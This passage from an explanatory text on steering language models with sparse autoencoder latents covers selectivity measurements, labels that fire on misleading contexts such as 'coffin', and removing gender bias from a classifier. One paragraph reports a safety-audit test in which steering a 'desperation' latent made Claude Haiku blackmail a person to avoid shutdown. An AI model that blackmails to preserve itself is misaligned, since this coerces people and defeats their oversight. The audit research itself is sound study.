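The researchers also measured how useful each latent was for predicting each concept. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a latent's usefulness that go to the four concepts, its disentanglement score is

1 + Σ pⱼ log₄ pⱼ

A latent scores 1 if it helps predict only one concept, ½ if it helps equally with two, and 0 if it helps equally with all four. The same calculation can be applied to a concept to measure how many latents contribute to predicting it.

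Most latents were useful for only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes improved as they were given more latents, up to about ten. With ReLU SAEs, they were still improving at 10–50 latents.

An analyst with these results would expect that steering one latent might not control a concept in every context, but would not affect other concepts.

### What steering changed

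For each value, Mueller and colleagues chose which latent to steer by estimating each latent's effect on the model's final layer. They set the chosen latent to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

Two ratios summarise the results. Selectivity divides a latent's effect on its own concept by the total size of its effects on the other concepts. If steering "science" raises the log-odds of science by 3 and shifts those of voice, tense and sentiment by a total of 10, its selectivity is 0.3. Independence divides a latent's effect on its own concept by the total size of the effects that other concepts' latents have on that concept.

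The table gives the averages at a training correlation of 0.1, with the best single result in parentheses.

| SAE | Pythia, selectivity | Pythia, independence | Gemma, selectivity | Gemma, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| TopK | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| SSAE | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |

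Steering usually raised the intended concept, but a selectivity of 0.25–0.33 means the side effects add up to three or four times the intended effect. Voice, tense and sentiment have seven values between them, so this total combines several side effects. At a selectivity of 0.3, the average side effect is about half the size of the intended one.

Correlation between features in the training data is unlikely to be the main cause here, although it can lead an SAE to mix them in one latent, as we saw earlier. Raising the training correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed most scores, and the largest change was an improvement in the selectivity of SSAEs on Pythia, from 0.33 to 0.62. The models also represent the four concepts separately, since a probe for any one of them performed at chance on the other three.

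The sentences are short and formulaic, and five times the maximum is a strong intervention. Weaker steering might have smaller side effects relative to its intended effect. But many steering experiments use similar strengths, because weaker steering often has no visible effect.

### Why separate directions can have overlapping effects

The researchers then steered two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They concluded that the latents act on separate parts of the activation, which they call disjointness, but that disjointness does not make their effects independent.

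Both can be true. For example, suppose the "science" latent and the "positive" latent write perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later layer computes sentiment by reading along (0.6, 0.8).

| Latents steered by 1 | Change in the sentiment reading |
|---|---|
| "science" | 0.6 |
| "positive" | 0.8 |
| both | 1.4 |

The effects are additive, so the interaction formula from the first section gives zero. Yet steering "science" changes sentiment almost as much as steering "positive" does. The side effect depends on the direction that the later layer reads, and training an SAE only to reconstruct activations provides no information about that direction.

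Additive effects are weaker evidence that the directions don't overlap. If "science" also wrote (0.6, 0.8), it would change the sentiment reading by 1.0 alone and by 1.8 together with "positive". The effects would still add up, because everything in the example is linear. The experiment does show that these latents barely interacted, unlike the "star" and "coffee" latents in the section on "Starbucks".

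Additivity also makes side effects easier to correct. In the example, steering "science" up by 1 and "positive" down by 0.75 leaves sentiment unchanged. But an analyst would have to measure the effect on sentiment first.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

A latent can also fail to steer because it detects a concept in the input without producing it in the output. Arad and colleagues, who found the "primary" latent that made Gemma repeat "school", score detection and production separately. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most.

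The input score looks at the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, and is the share of them that are among those 20. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and steer the latent hard. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is the increase in

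(1 − r/V) · p

The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it moderately makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The few latents that score well on both often continue a phrase instead of introducing a concept. For example, steering one that promotes "contact" makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

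Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. About 60% had output scores below 0.01. Steered texts contained an average of 0.5–0.6 intended tokens with no filter and 1.1–1.4 with the strictest filter.

The filter also helped on AxBench, a benchmark that scores whether steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering originally scored 0.191, and Arad and colleagues reached 0.546. But their run without the filter scored 0.293, so filtering nearly doubled the score. Filtering also discards concepts whose latents have low output scores, so the remaining set is easier. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored 1.075.

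Steering a latent with a high output score can still have side effects, because the score measures only the effect on the intended tokens. Mueller and colleagues had chosen latents by their effect on the output, so the side effects they found did not come from steering with latents that only detect a concept.

When a concept is spread over many latents, steering with several of them may help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Latents whose directions were close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests adding related latents that a standard ranking would leave out.

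### Two latents for "green"

The output score tests a latent on one neutral prompt, but a latent may matter only for certain questions. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two latents in one of Anthropic's models that seem to mean the same thing. Both fire on text about green, promote words for green, and are active when someone asks the model what colour grass is. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

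Their connections to later latents explain the difference. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections by TWERA, which weights each connection by how often the two latents are active together (see the section on ACETYLCHOLINE). The latent that changed the answer connects to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connects to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. They therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and this time inhibiting the other latent changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

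They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that one, using different information each time. The score is

(rank of the correct latent − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

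| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| texts and later latents | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

Texts alone were barely better than guessing. Knowing the later latents helped more than knowing the promoted tokens, but the gain was modest. With all three kinds of information, the average score corresponds to ranking the correct latent about second in a group of four. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

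The method may still be useful in safety audits, where many latents can look relevant to a worrying behaviour. Goel and colleagues examined several latents for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Only one of the latents had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents for discussing it. Steering that latent upward made Haiku resort to blackmail, but steering the others did not.

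### Coffee, coffins and poison

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined how reliable feature labels are across contexts. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and began by repeating some of Anthropic's results. Latent 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Turning up the latent changed the answer to coffee.

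Other coffee latents were less reliable:

| Label | What the latent responded to |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" (layer 18) | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" (layer 17) | words near a mention of coffee, such as "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |

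The latent for "coff" had the same flaw when steered. When the researchers suppressed it on a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words such as "casket". Someone who suppressed this latent to stop a model from discussing coffee could miss this effect, because they would have no reason to test the model on funerals.

Layer 18 alone had five latents with labels about coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture. The labels did not predict which latent would respond most strongly to which words, so an analyst could not have used them to choose between the five latents.

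The output also depended on the strength of steering. Turning up a latent for tennis slightly changed the favourite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer, and only stronger steering produced tennis. Steering with a latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and hot tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8.

Ronge and colleagues selected these examples by hand, so the examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. The appearance of soccer may also be partly due to chance. The model chose its words with some randomness, and the researchers used one fixed random seed, so a small change in the probabilities could have changed which sport it chose. Repeating the test with many seeds would show whether the latent promotes soccer.

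### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Latents can work well despite these problems when the task is narrow. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender.

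The researchers identified the 67 latents that contributed most to its decisions. For each one, they read the texts that activated it and checked which tokens became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the latents unrelated to profession, including one that promotes language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. They call this method SHIFT.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignores it. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

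| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| after removing 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| after removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The corrected classifier almost matched one trained on balanced data, although the researchers corrected it without balanced labels. When they retrained it on the original biased biographies, it did not go back to relying on gender. Removing 55 neurons worked much worse, with accuracies of 75.5% for profession and 73.2% for gender, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove.

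SHIFT avoids several of the problems described above. It removes a whole group of latents, so it doesn't matter that gender is spread over many of them. The researchers judged each latent by its effects as well as by the texts that activate it. And the classifier has only one output, so the edit could damage the model's knowledge of tense or sentiment without affecting the result.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the method as one of the tests in SAEBench. The test removes the latents most related to gender and measures how much profession accuracy improves. A large improvement suggests that the SAE has separate latents for gender and profession.

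*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that finds relevant latents with less computation. It records the latents' activity on many inputs and fits a regression that predicts later latents from as few earlier ones as possible. The links it finds are statistical associations, because it doesn't intervene on the model. On the gender-and-profession task, using these links corrected the classifier about as well as earlier methods did, with much less computation.

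### Steering with known side effects

An analyst who knows a latent's side effects may be able to accept them or correct for them. Ronge and colleagues compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs without knowing every mechanism but require evidence about benefits and side effects. They argue that safety work should likewise focus on what happens when someone changes a latent and how reliably we can predict it.

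Measuring this for every latent would take a lot of computation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict it from statistics that require no steering, such as how close a latent's direction is to those of other latents, which latents it fires with and which tokens it promotes. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan measured whether steering changed the output in a consistent direction across contexts, and how many later latents it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output.

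The reason to expect such predictions to work is similar to the example with science and sentiment. For a small push of size α along direction d, a later latent changes by approximately

α · (g · d)

where g is the direction to which that latent is most sensitive. A direction that overlaps with the sensitive directions of many later latents will therefore disturb many of them.

Duan's predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly a latent fires. On new text in GPT-2 Small, the latents predicted to be clean were more consistent and disturbed fewer latents. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on consistency, and in Llama-3.1-8B only on disturbing fewer latents. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. The most useful statistics differed between models, so an analyst would have to fit and check the predictions again for each model.

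Side effects measured at one steering strength may not be the same at another. Duan added each direction at a strength of 1, while many steering experiments use much higher strengths. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that with a TopK SAE, doubling the strength from 10 to 20 made the perplexity ratio 4.34 times as large. This ratio compares how badly the model predicts text with and without steering.

Imperfect steering is easiest to justify when the possible failures are few enough to test. The profession classifier had to work for four groups, so the researchers could check them all. But a chatbot receives prompts that nobody anticipated, and even a careful test measures only the side effects its designers thought to look for. For example, if Mueller and colleagues had labelled their sentences only for domain, the "science" latents would have seemed to work well.

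Joshi and colleagues make a related point about refusals. If steering makes a model refuse harmful requests in a test, this shows that steering works under the tested conditions, but not that the model would also refuse when someone uses a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. A developer who relies on steering for safety would therefore have to keep testing it as new jailbreaks appear.
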